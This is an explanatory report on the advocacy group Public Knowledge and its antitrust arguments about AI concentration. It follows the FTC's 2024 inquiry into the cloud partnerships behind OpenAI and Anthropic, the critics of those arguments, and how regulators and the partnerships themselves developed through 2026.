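# Public Knowledge's antitrust concerns about concentration in AI

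## Public Knowledge and the FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships, to January 2024

Public Knowledge is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that works on copyright, telecommunications and internet law. David Bollier, Gigi Sohn and Laurie Racine founded it in 2001, and its *Mission Statement* gives its aims as freedom of expression, an open internet and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. Since late 2023 the group has also warned about threats to competition in generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produce text, images, code or other content. It worries that the technology will entrench already dominant firms, chiefly Google, Microsoft and Amazon, because they own much of the computing power, hold much of the data and control many of the routes to users.

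Public Knowledge has addressed concentration in AI directly in only one joint filing to the US antitrust agencies, a few press statements, and some essays and letters. An early example dates from 25 January 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, ordered five companies to hand over details of their AI partnerships. In these partnerships, a large technology company invests in an AI developer without buying it, and usually supplies the developer's cloud computing (rented processing power and storage).

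### The organisation and its funders

Public Knowledge files comments with agencies, testifies before Congress, publishes papers and issues press statements, but it has no enforcement power. It operates on a modest scale, with gross receipts of about $4.2 million in its 2023 tax filing and 18 staff listed on its *Our Team* page in 2026.

Four people matter for Public Knowledge's work on AI and competition. Chris Lewis became chief executive in 2019, succeeding Gene Kimmelman, a former chief counsel of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, according to Axios (2019). Charlotte Slaiman, who had worked in the FTC's Anticompetitive Practices Division, led competition policy and became a vice president. Elise Phillips, a policy counsel, had drafted antitrust legislation for Representative Pramila Jayapal, clerked for FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter and held a policy fellowship at Amazon,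 according to Public Knowledge's notice of her appointment. Nicholas Garcia, a former cybercrime and fraud prosecutor in the Bronx, coordinates the group's work on AI. Slaiman has since left and later advised Slaughter at the FTC, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Charlotte Slaiman*. Phillips no longer appears on the staff list.

Four of the five companies that received the FTC's orders were Public Knowledge donors by the end of 2024. Public Knowledge's *2023 Annual Giving From Major Supporters & Sponsors* (2025) lists Google, Microsoft and Meta in the band that starts at $100,000, and Amazon in the band that starts at $25,000. The 2024 list on Public Knowledge's funding page keeps all four in the same bands and adds OpenAI at $100,000 or more. Anthropic, the fifth recipient of the orders, is on neither list, though the lists leave out donors who asked for anonymity.

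Public Knowledge reports donations in bands, which makes it hard to judge how much this money matters. The next band up in 2023 began at $300,000, so Google, Microsoft and Meta together gave between 7 and 22 per cent of that year's receipts. Foundations supply most of the revenue, and the group caps any one corporation at 10 per cent of its annual budget. Companies with grievances against the large platforms also contribute, including the search engine DuckDuckGo and the review site Yelp. A reader could therefore suspect bias for or against those platforms. The group did ask for tougher rules on several of its largest corporate donors.

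### From user data to computing power

Public Knowledge's argument about AI grew out of older work on platforms. Its fullest early version dates from September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT's release. In *Testimony of Charlotte Slaiman*, Slaiman (2021) told a Senate antitrust subcommittee that the root problem was gatekeeper power, which is a dominant platform's power over other businesses' ability to reach their customers. A gatekeeper that also competes against those businesses can rank its own products first and cut rivals off.

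Slaiman argued that data helps keep competitors out. Data about a user becomes more valuable when a company combines it with other data, so a firm with a phone system, a map, a browser and a video site can predict behaviour better than a firm with only one of them. A rival would have to enter several markets at once. Platforms usually reply that data ages quickly and that a newcomer can soon collect its own. Slaiman answered that users remain locked in, so the incumbents keep collecting new data on top of what they already hold.

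Her remedies included letting users move their data and connect across services, banning platforms from favouring their own products, tightening merger rules and, in some cases, forcing companies to separate business lines. She also said much of the conduct she described would be hard to stop under existing antitrust law, though the group later asked enforcers to use that law on AI.

ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank, disputed the premise the same day, responding that data is a means of competing and does not by itself determine business success. Slaiman's testimony is open to this criticism because she asserted that doubling a company's data makes it many times more useful but offered no measurement of the effect. Her point about lock-in holds without that claim.

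Generative AI added a scarcer input, the enormous amount of computing needed to train a large model. *Exploring Antitrust and Platform Power in Generative AI* (2023) notes that developers often do this training on infrastructure and chips that belong to Amazon or Google. By December 2023, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and ten other groups, including Public Knowledge, had written to Lael Brainard, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, arguing that the high cost of AI infrastructure gave the largest technology firms a built-in advantage. They called those firms' acquisitions and minority stakes "dangerous to competition in the AI sector", naming Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and those of Google and Amazon in Anthropic. They also asked the administration to explore structural separation, non-discrimination rules and public alternatives. Because the letter was a coalition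 text, its wording cannot be attributed to Public Knowledge alone, but it is blunter than anything the group said in its own name in January 2024.

### The antitrust laws in play

Antitrust enforcers rely mainly on two old statutes. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids firms to monopolise a market or try to. Size alone is lawful, so an enforcer must prove that a firm has monopoly power and that it shut rivals out by some means other than a better product. The Justice Department was already using Section 2 against Google over search. Section 7 of the Clayton Act is forward-looking and bars acquisitions of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

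Enforcers learn of such deals early through premerger notification. Companies must report acquisitions above a size threshold, $111.4 million in January 2024, and then usually wait 30 days before closing. The FTC and the Justice Department publish guidelines on how they assess mergers, which do not bind courts. The 2023 Merger Guidelines, issued five weeks before the AI inquiry, cover deals that entrench a dominant position or let a firm restrict products its rivals need. They also cover minority stakes, which can harm competition by giving the investor influence over the target, less incentive to compete with it, or access to its confidential plans.

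### The three partnerships in January 2024

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion (O'Brien, 2024, *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership*). It invested again in 2021, and on 23 January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a further multibillion-dollar commitment. Microsoft never disclosed the total, but Bass and Nylen (2023, *Microsoft says it’s not an OpenAI shareholder*) put the new round at $10 billion and the total investment at $13 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that part of the investment came as computing power. Microsoft (2023) described its cloud service, Azure, as the exclusive provider for all OpenAI's research, products and developer services. Microsoft also had exclusive rights to much of what OpenAI built.

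On paper, a nonprofit governed OpenAI, and Microsoft had no vote. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft a few minutes' notice. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors then helped force the board to reinstate Altman. At one point Microsoft said it would hire Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer's seat on the board. Nadella said "we definitely don't have control". Microsoft did not control the dismissal, but its part in Altman's return makes that statement rather less convincing.

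Amazon's deal with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, dates from 25 September 2023. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake and that Anthropic's governance would not change. By January 2024 Amazon had invested $1.25 billion and held an option to invest another $2.75 billion, which it exercised that March. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, became Anthropic's "primary" cloud provider. Amazon said that Anthropic planned to run most of its workloads on AWS, would build future models on Amazon's chips, and would offer those models to AWS customers.

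Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later disclosed less visible rights that Amazon held in its partnership with Anthropic. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes the cloud and licensing terms as non-exclusive and the equity as non-voting, but finds that Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Amazon had the right to hear first of any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer.

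Google invested in Anthropic before Amazon did. Meyer (2023), in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*, reported that Google invested $300 million early in 2023 for a stake of about 10 per cent and became Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider". In October Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, $500 million at once and the rest over time, according to Reuters' *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2023). Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023) gave a higher figure, $550 million, for Google's earlier investment that year. It also reported, from one unnamed person, that Anthropic had signed a multi-year cloud contract with Google worth more than the new investment. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had non-voting shares, no board seat, a non-exclusive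 cloud arrangement with Anthropic, and consultation rights under a side letter first signed in October 2022.

These deals differ in how much choice of cloud supplier the developer had, which matters for the antitrust case. OpenAI could buy cloud computing only from Microsoft, so rival providers could not sell to an important customer. Anthropic had two competing suppliers, and its turn towards AWS surprised some people inside Google. A developer with two suppliers can switch between them, although switching gets harder once it has built its models around one supplier's chips.

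### How a stake can escape merger review

The duty to notify covers purchases of voting shares, assets and control of entities that are not corporations. Federal rules define control of such an entity as a right to at least half of its profits, or of its assets if it dissolves. According to Bass and Nylen, Microsoft had negotiated for "almost half" of OpenAI's financial returns until it recovered its investment, up to a cap. On that description, Microsoft's share was just below the threshold for control. A person familiar with the matter told them that Microsoft had not reported the deal because it did not amount to control under US law.

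The Anthropic deals had a different structure but a similar result. Amazon's investment and Google's October investment were both made through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. According to the CMA, these notes would convert into non-voting stock. Because neither the notes nor that stock are voting shares, a company can invest billions this way without a premerger filing.

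Section 7 can still apply to the deals, because it covers transactions of any size, reported or not, and purchases of part of a company's stock as well as all of it. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemical maker du Pont had violated it with a 23 per cent stake in General Motors, a major customer for its paints and fabrics. The AI deals come close to this pattern of a supplier holding a minority stake in its customer. Without a filing, however, the agencies get no documents or waiting period and must learn the terms some other way. Microsoft could also dispute whether Section 7, which covers stock and assets, applies to its arrangement with OpenAI at all, because its spokesperson said it owned no portion of OpenAI and was simply entitled to a share of profits.

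Other countries use different legal tests, but they also had trouble applying them to these deals. Germany's competition authority found that Microsoft's investment would give it a "material competitive influence" over OpenAI, but declined to review the deal because OpenAI did too little business in Germany. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that confers only "material influence", a lower test than control. It still closed its cases on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic in late 2024. Anthropic's British sales and the companies' market shares were too small in Amazon's case, and the evidence did not show material influence in Google's.

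### The FTC's orders and Public Knowledge's response

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency compel companies to provide information for a study, without accusing them of breaking any law. On 25 January 2024 the FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3–0 to send such orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, with 45 days to reply. The agency asked for the partnership agreements, the strategic reasons for them, and details of how the partnerships worked in practice, including decisions about product releases, oversight rights and the topics of regular meetings. It also asked for the companies' analysis of market shares and competitors, information on competition for the inputs that generative AI needs, and anything they had given other governments on the same questions.

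Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said the study would show whether dominant companies' investments "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition". William Kovacic, a former chair, read the orders as a signal to the industry that the agency was watching and would be ready to act if the time came, according to the South China Morning Post's *US opens antitrust probe on investments by Microsoft in OpenAI*. Microsoft responded that collaboration between American firms kept the country ahead in AI. Google said it hoped the study would shed light on companies that lock in their customers. The FTC's staff published their findings in January 2025.

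Public Knowledge issued its own statement the same day, in Phillips's name. She pointed to incumbents that hold large amounts of user data and also own key cloud infrastructure, and said this combination "raise[s] questions on whether the market is poised for healthy competition". She considered the study crucial and hoped it would lead to a more competitive market and strong oversight.

In the statement, Phillips welcomed a study and alleged no violation. She named no excluded rival, proposed no remedy, and did not distinguish OpenAI's exclusive cloud contract from Anthropic's looser ones. That restraint was reasonable for a press statement about an inquiry that had just begun, since the contracts were confidential and the FTC had issued its orders to obtain them.

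Public information at the time supported Phillips's concern about cloud ownership more than her concern about user data. The companies had announced terms on computing, chips, licences and distribution, but none had announced that a developer would receive an investor's consumer data. Her point about user data therefore bears more directly on the models that Google, Microsoft and Amazon might build themselves than on the partnerships the FTC had set out to study.

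## The argument and the filing to the FTC and Justice Department, 2024

Slaiman explained the reasoning behind the group's concern in *Challenging Big Tech in the Age of AI*, an essay Public Knowledge published on 27 February 2024, a month after the FTC issued its orders. (A footnote in one of the group's later filings dates the essay to July 2023, but that must be wrong, because Slaiman refers in it to the 2023 trial over Google's search business as "last year's".) In September, the group submitted a version of the argument to the FTC and the Justice Department.

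Slaiman argued that monopolists are most vulnerable when technology changes, and that they protect themselves by buying new competitors or shutting them out. When people moved from computers to phones, Facebook struggled and Instagram thrived, so Facebook bought Instagram. Microsoft controlled the operating system through which software makers reached computer users, and it saw that the web browser would give software makers another way to reach those users. It used several tactics to exclude Netscape, a browser maker, and ended up in a landmark antitrust case.

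Generative AI could have been another such moment, but Slaiman thought the large platforms had seen it coming, prepared for years, and in some ways already extended their gatekeeper power into the new industry. She expected significant consolidation around them even if governments adopted pro-competition policies. She also thought AI might be more prone than earlier platform markets to tipping, in which a leader's advantages reinforce themselves until the market becomes a monopoly or oligopoly.

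The claim about foresight is too strong. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the economics of large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe Google's two AI labs as surprised by the rapid rise of the language models behind chatbots. But Slaiman's argument doesn't depend on foresight, only on the platforms already owning what a newcomer would have to obtain.

### How power would carry over

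Computing is her clearest example. She wrote that Sam Altman had hoped to keep OpenAI a nonprofit but agreed to the partnership with Microsoft after he realised how much computing power it would need. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for leading models roughly tripled each year over some fifteen years, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 took about $130 million of computing. Few start-ups can pay that without a rich backer, which then has power over them. Korinek and Vipra warn that Microsoft, which had begun building its own competing models, could use its exclusive cloud contract to "strangle OpenAI".

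A platform's private stock of text, images and video would help extend its market power into AI if that data made better models and rivals could find no substitute. Slaiman said AI companies were in a "mad dash" for content, which they licensed, scraped from the web or already controlled. Google and Meta train models on material from their own platforms, while companies with large amounts of data increasingly restrict the crawlers that collect it for others.

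Skilled researchers are also scarce, which Slaiman mentioned only briefly. Korinek and Vipra explain why this might favour incumbents: researchers want to work alongside other good researchers and where they can run large experiments, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to lure them away.

The last advantage is distribution. A company with a search engine or an office suite can offer an AI feature to its existing users, while a start-up has to attract its own. Slaiman pointed to Google's contracts for default placement in browsers and on phones, and to testimony by Microsoft's Satya Nadella that generative AI had not changed the fundamentals of search. Nadella had an interest in saying this because Microsoft runs a rival search engine.

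### The September 2024 comments

The two agencies had asked for public comment on serial acquisitions and "roll-ups", in which a company builds market power through many purchases that may each look too small to matter. Public Knowledge replied jointly with the Responsible Online Commerce Coalition, whose members sell through Amazon and other platforms and so have their own interest in restraining those platforms.

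The two groups named six deals. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and $15 million in Mistral, a French AI developer, and had hired key staff from the start-up Inflection. Google had invested in Anthropic and, in 2014, had bought the British AI lab DeepMind. Amazon had hired 66 per cent of the employees of another start-up, Adept. The two groups thought these deals suggested "a concerted strategy to control AI innovation", but they offered no evidence that the three companies acted together, and rivals competing to establish themselves in AI would produce the same pattern.

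The filing's best evidence for a roll-up is in a footnote citing Georgetown University researchers. They found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had bought at least 89 AI companies in a decade and tended to choose younger ones.

In their comments, Public Knowledge and its partner paid particular attention to reverse acqui-hires. In an ordinary acqui-hire, a company buys a start-up mainly to get its staff. In a reverse acqui-hire, it hires the staff and often licenses the technology without buying the start-up. Korinek and Vipra, who call such arrangements "acquisitions-by-proxy", report that Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff in March 2024 alongside a licensing deal worth about $650 million. They also include Amazon's deal with Adept and Google's with the chatbot company Character.ai. Public Knowledge and its partner left out the Character.ai deal.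 They argued that reverse acqui-hires can remove a competitor while escaping the rules on reporting mergers, and asked the agencies to investigate such deals even if they had not triggered a review.

### Which deal fits which theory

The two groups described three ways such deals could do harm. First, a partnership might work as a de facto vertical merger, in which a supplier and its customer start to act as one firm. A cloud provider could then offer its partner better terms than it offers the partner's rivals, or the partner could stop buying from other clouds. Second, a killer acquisition removes a young firm to prevent the competition it might have offered. Third, the loss of a potential competitor is a broader category that includes deals where the product may survive but the start-up can no longer grow into an independent rival.

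The comments do not match the six deals to these theories. On the known terms, they fit roughly as follows.

| Deal | Closest theory | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | De facto vertical merger | Microsoft had no vote and said it owned no part of OpenAI |
| Microsoft and Mistral | None clearly | The stake was tiny |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Loss of a potential competitor | Inflection might not have lasted as a rival |
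| Google and Anthropic | De facto vertical merger | Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon |
| Google and DeepMind | Loss of a potential competitor | The purchase was ten years old |
| Amazon and Adept | Loss of a potential competitor | Adept might not have lasted as a rival |

OpenAI's exclusive contract makes it the strongest case. Google's stake in Anthropic raises a problem that the two groups missed. Anthropic was already an actual competitor, because its Claude competes directly with Google's Gemini. Korinek and Vipra ranked Google second and Anthropic fourth in the world in November 2024. Google might compete less hard against a firm it partly owns, and the Merger Guidelines that the two groups invoked cover this concern.

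None of the six looks much like a killer acquisition. Google kept DeepMind, merged it with its own AI lab and develops Gemini there. For Inflection and Adept, an enforcer would have to show that the start-up could have carried on alone. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of leading models was an important factor in both takeovers, which suggests that the two firms might have stopped competing anyway.

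Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, had already told the Justice Department that July that such deals showed no obvious signs of being killer acquisitions. They are persuasive on Mistral, where Microsoft's stake was less than 1 per cent. They are less persuasive in arguing that all these partnerships involve minority stakes and no change of control. That does not describe the Inflection deal, in which the people and the licence mattered most. Section 7 also does not require control, as the du Pont case showed. On the figures that Manne and colleagues quote, Amazon's $4 billion would equal about 22 per cent of Anthropic's $18.4 billion valuation, although its actual share depends on the terms of conversion.

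Their better point is that OpenAI was the early leader in chatbots, and its most serious challengers might be the large technology firms and the start-ups they finance. If so, blocking those investments could protect OpenAI from competition. Public Knowledge and its partner did not address this possibility.

### How good was the evidence?

The comments rely heavily on journalism. About three in five of the 25 footnotes cite news or magazine articles, and four cite the same article in The Verge. The two groups did not define a market or give market shares, so a reader cannot tell how much power any of these deals added. They also left out Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, one of the three partnerships the FTC was studying, an odd omission in a joint filing with a coalition of businesses that depend on Amazon.

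The two groups also made smaller mistakes. They wrote that Microsoft had taken key talent from both Inflection and Google DeepMind, citing a Reuters report on its hiring of Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind but came to Microsoft from Inflection, so they seem to have counted one hire twice. They also defined tipping as what happens when small or new competitors play an outsized part in shifting a market, which is close to the opposite of what Slaiman meant by it in February.

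These faults would defeat a legal complaint, but they matter less in a reply to a request for information because the agencies can get the contracts themselves. Still, most of the information in the comments was already available in the press.

The two groups also described harms to consumers, workers and security. They argued that consumers would find it harder to switch because companies build AI features that work only on their own platforms and hold data that users would lose by leaving. This is plausible, and Korinek and Vipra agree that users' inertia makes a dominant position more stable. But the two groups' support for the point about lost data is weak, because they cited Slaiman's essay, which does not discuss switching.

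Public Knowledge and its partner argued that as fewer firms control the industry, workers have fewer employers to choose from and lose bargaining power over wages. They also complained that demand for AI experts was draining talent from start-ups. A shortage of experts normally pushes pay up, and Korinek and Vipra describe salaries for leading AI developers as "exorbitant". The argument about bargaining power works better for writers and artists, whose skills are not as scarce.

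The security argument was that if many applications depend on one company's model, a single error, bias or attack can affect all of them. That risk is real, but it comes from how widely people use a model, so a popular model from a fully independent developer would pose it too.

### Chips and cloud in the December letter

On 17 December 2024 Public Knowledge (2024) wrote to Senators Amy Klobuchar and Mike Lee, the leaders of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. Most of the letter concerns antitrust enforcement in general, but the group also raised a new concern, that parts of the semiconductor market were consolidating. This widened its argument beyond Google, Microsoft and Amazon, because Nvidia is the dominant supplier of AI chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia held 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which developers use to train models.

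The letter also contains Public Knowledge's plainest account of how cloud providers might use their power. The group warned the senators that the largest providers could "influence which AI companies succeed or fail through pricing and access decisions". A provider that backs one developer could charge that developer's rivals more, or make them wait when chips are scarce. Public Knowledge gave no example of a provider doing so. It cited its own September comments on the partnerships and Slaiman's essay on the cloud, so it stated the claim more clearly but added no evidence. The group's online policy library also has a one-page brief on the subject, *AI and Competition (One-Pager)*.

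### Is data a barrier to entry?

Critics have focused on data, which Public Knowledge had stressed since 2021. Manne and colleagues argue that data brings diminishing returns, so having enough matters more than having the most. They also point out that Google and Meta held far more user data than OpenAI, yet ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors in April 2023, compared with 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard. The most useful data is often specific to the task. Uber, for example, entered the taxi business with no customer data and collected it afterwards.

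Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, add that newcomers can instead scrape the web, use open datasets, buy from data brokers, or train on synthetic (software-generated) data. Unlike a social network, a chatbot also does not become more useful to one person because others have joined.

Abbott and Marar's case rests partly on their definition of a barrier to entry, which includes a cost only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a policy meant to remove it. They add that where capital markets work well, even very large capital requirements are no barrier. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has largely conceded that neither computing nor data is a barrier. Public Knowledge uses "barrier" in its everyday sense, for anything that makes it hard for a new firm to enter the market, so the two sides disagree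 partly because they define the word differently.

ChatGPT's success is good evidence against the idea that the firm with the most user data wins. It has little bearing on Slaiman's wider argument, because OpenAI was relying on Microsoft's money and computers when it took the lead.

Korinek and Vipra take a middle position. They agree that user data is not the main source of improvement in these models and that network effects are much weaker than on older platforms. But they expect high-quality public text to run short, which would make private collections more valuable. They cite a finding that 79 per cent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers.

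Korinek and Vipra expect concentration mainly because of economies of scale. A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. A $130 million training bill comes to $130 per customer with a million customers, but $1.30 with 100 million. As training costs rise, a market of a given size has room for fewer developers. A growing market has room for more, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster. They also describe a feedback loop in which the lab with the best model uses it to build the next one sooner, extending its lead.

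No monopoly had emerged by November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra found "fierce competition" and counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this to show that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, which suggests that the main obstacle is money and computing power rather than data. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, thought it too early to say how competition in generative AI would develop.

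### Who can pay for training data?

Public Knowledge regards paid licences for training data as a potential barrier that favours large firms, but it did not say so clearly at first. Garcia and Rose (2023), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, told the US Copyright Office that training a model on copyrighted work is lawful. They warned that heavy damages could effectively force developers to buy licences, which they called "undesirable". For their reasons, they referred the Office to their answer to another question, but the filing does not contain that answer.

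Public Knowledge made the competition argument plainly in 2025, in *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, a two-part post on news publishers and AI. It wrote that licensing costs could become another barrier for smaller developers. If training data became expensive, only rich companies could afford it, and they would probably deal only with the largest publishers. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, for instance, is worth $250 million over five years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also argues that costly licences help the largest firms lock in their position. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) predicts consolidation on both sides, with fewer large publishers selling and fewer large AI firms buying. Abbott and Marar reply that data owners have every reason to sell to small firms as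 well as big ones, which is true but does not help a small firm that cannot afford the price.

In their September 2024 comments, Public Knowledge and its partner complained that large technology companies were using their market power to strike "one-sided deals with big media companies". This is in tension with the complaint that licences keep small developers out, because paying publishers more would make licences even harder for those developers to afford. Both complaints can be true, since a company may be strong enough to underpay a publisher and still pay more than a start-up could. But no single change in price would resolve both, which is why the group became interested in collective licensing, where one body negotiates for many publishers.

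The evidence of this one-sidedness is stronger now than it was in 2024. As Public Knowledge explained in the same 2025 post, publishers cannot keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries without risking their place in its search results. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* found that publishers with licensing deals at first received noticeably more clicks from AI services than those without, but that this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025.

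Public Knowledge's own view of copyright also weakens the publishers' bargaining position, because a developer that doesn't need permission to train has less reason to pay for it. That view benefits Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all donors to the group. But Public Knowledge was already championing fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, when Google won its book-scanning case in 2015.

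## What the FTC found and how the partnerships changed, 2025 to 2026

Public Knowledge had to rely largely on press reports for its September 2024 comments. On 17 January 2025, the FTC published the results of its own study. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by staff of the agency's Office of Technology, draws on contracts and internal documents that the five companies had supplied by September 2024, and on public information up to January 2025.

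The agency blacked out many passages in the published version to protect trade secrets, and staff often attribute a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it. Staff also said they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis or assessed whether anyone had broken the law.

### What the staff observed

By the time of the study's release, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Much of this money was due to return to the investors as spending on their cloud services. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, the latter being more than Google had invested. FTC staff could cite only a press report of "billions" for OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft.

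Staff called this "circular spending". One cloud provider had said publicly that it negotiated its investment and its cloud contract separately, but documents from several companies suggested that those companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another document shows that a provider expected to lose little if its partner failed, because it could resell the computing power or use it itself.

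These documents support Public Knowledge's argument that a partnership can resemble a vertical merger, because they show that the investor was also securing a customer. They don't show that any provider refused to serve its partner's rivals, which would be the more damaging part of that theory.

The evidence on control is mixed. Some cloud providers could advise the developer's management or received advance notice of important decisions, and they used these rights to varying degrees. Microsoft had given up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Some companies' papers discussed the possibility of a cloud provider eventually buying its partner outright, though other companies were less keen. This amounts to influence but falls short of the concerted strategy that Public Knowledge and its coalition partner had suspected.

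A less familiar term effectively required at least one developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly. The developer could not launch a new model on its own service first, or keep a much better version for its own customers. Such a developer can still compete with its investor on price or service, but it has lost an obvious way to draw customers away from the investor's cloud.

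The partnerships also gave cloud providers detailed information about companies they compete with, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models. One provider saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to its partner's model output and planned to train its own models on it. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. On this point the staff found a stronger argument than Public Knowledge had made in its September comments, which concentrated on supply and acquisitions.

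The study also lends some support to Elise Phillips's January 2024 concern about user data, which the partners' public announcements had not supported. Staff found that at least one developer had sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products, and one cloud provider wrote that its partner would use its data. Redactions hide what kind of data this was and how much the developer received.

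### The harms staff thought might follow

In Section 5 of the study, staff listed "areas to watch", starting with access to computing power. A cloud provider with a stake in one developer might limit what it sold to others. Public Knowledge had made a similar point to the Senate a month earlier. Staff had some evidence that computing power was scarce. In 2023 one provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing. One provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its scarce chips.

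A shortage combined with bulk discounts can hurt small firms even if no one plans to exclude them. FTC staff did not know whether that provider's shortage had continued. They found that some partners' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, but could not say whether other big customers had privately negotiated similar terms.

Switching costs were another worry. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership. Moving can be harder still for a developer that relies on Amazon's or Google's own chips. At the time, those chips were available only through the two companies' clouds, so a developer that left would also have to rewrite the software that runs on them.

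All five commissioners voted to publish, but the two Republicans rejected Section 5. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships. He advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns, but wrote that the study left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant part in shaping AI markets.

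Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair three days later, thought AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the large platforms' dominance. He wanted the agency to stop the platforms from blunting that challenge by controlling AI innovators. Charlotte Slaiman had made much the same argument in her 2024 essay. Ferguson objected to the quality of the evidence, and he had a point, since staff themselves said that judging the effect on competition would require information from companies outside the study. Still, staff had presented the harms as possibilities, and if an agency waits for proof before naming a risk, companies will usually have signed the contracts by then.

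The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* was more dismissive, arguing that the study "simply does not have any disturbing findings". That claim is hard to accept when the study describes a company's plan to train its own models on its partner's output, even if the contract allowed it.

Defenders of the partnerships argue more persuasively that the deals let young firms compete at all. The study contains evidence for this. At least one company believed that only a few developers could move beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way to get the necessary computing power. Developers also gained technical help and access to business customers.

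Yet a developer's need for money and computing does not explain why its investor should see its revenue figures or limit how it launches its products. FTC staff could not tell whether the developers could have obtained the money and computing without the other terms. If they could have, the restrictions are hard to justify as necessary for entering the market.

### Regulators leave the deals in place

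Britain's CMA also examined these deals under merger law. In September 2024 it found that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology could together count as a merger. That finding supports Public Knowledge's view that reverse acqui-hires deserve review. But the CMA cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

In March 2025 the CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. The CMA decided this case, like those on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, on whether it had the power to act, and did not find that any of the three partnerships was good for competition.

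Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department appears to have brought a case against any of the three partnerships since the study, but the companies have changed the partnerships considerably on their own.

### OpenAI finds other suppliers

On 21 January 2025, four days after the FTC published its study, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply new computing capacity before turning to anyone else. That right ended in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent, and OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

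OpenAI now has several very large suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which tallies computing contracts, puts OpenAI's agreement with Oracle at about $300 billion and Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $248 billion. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon is $110 billion of that, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

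Pressure from regulators may have somewhat affected the relationship, since Reuters reported in 2024 that Microsoft left OpenAI's board to stave off antitrust scrutiny. But exclusivity more likely ended because OpenAI needed more computing power. The FTC study cites an October 2024 report that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers.

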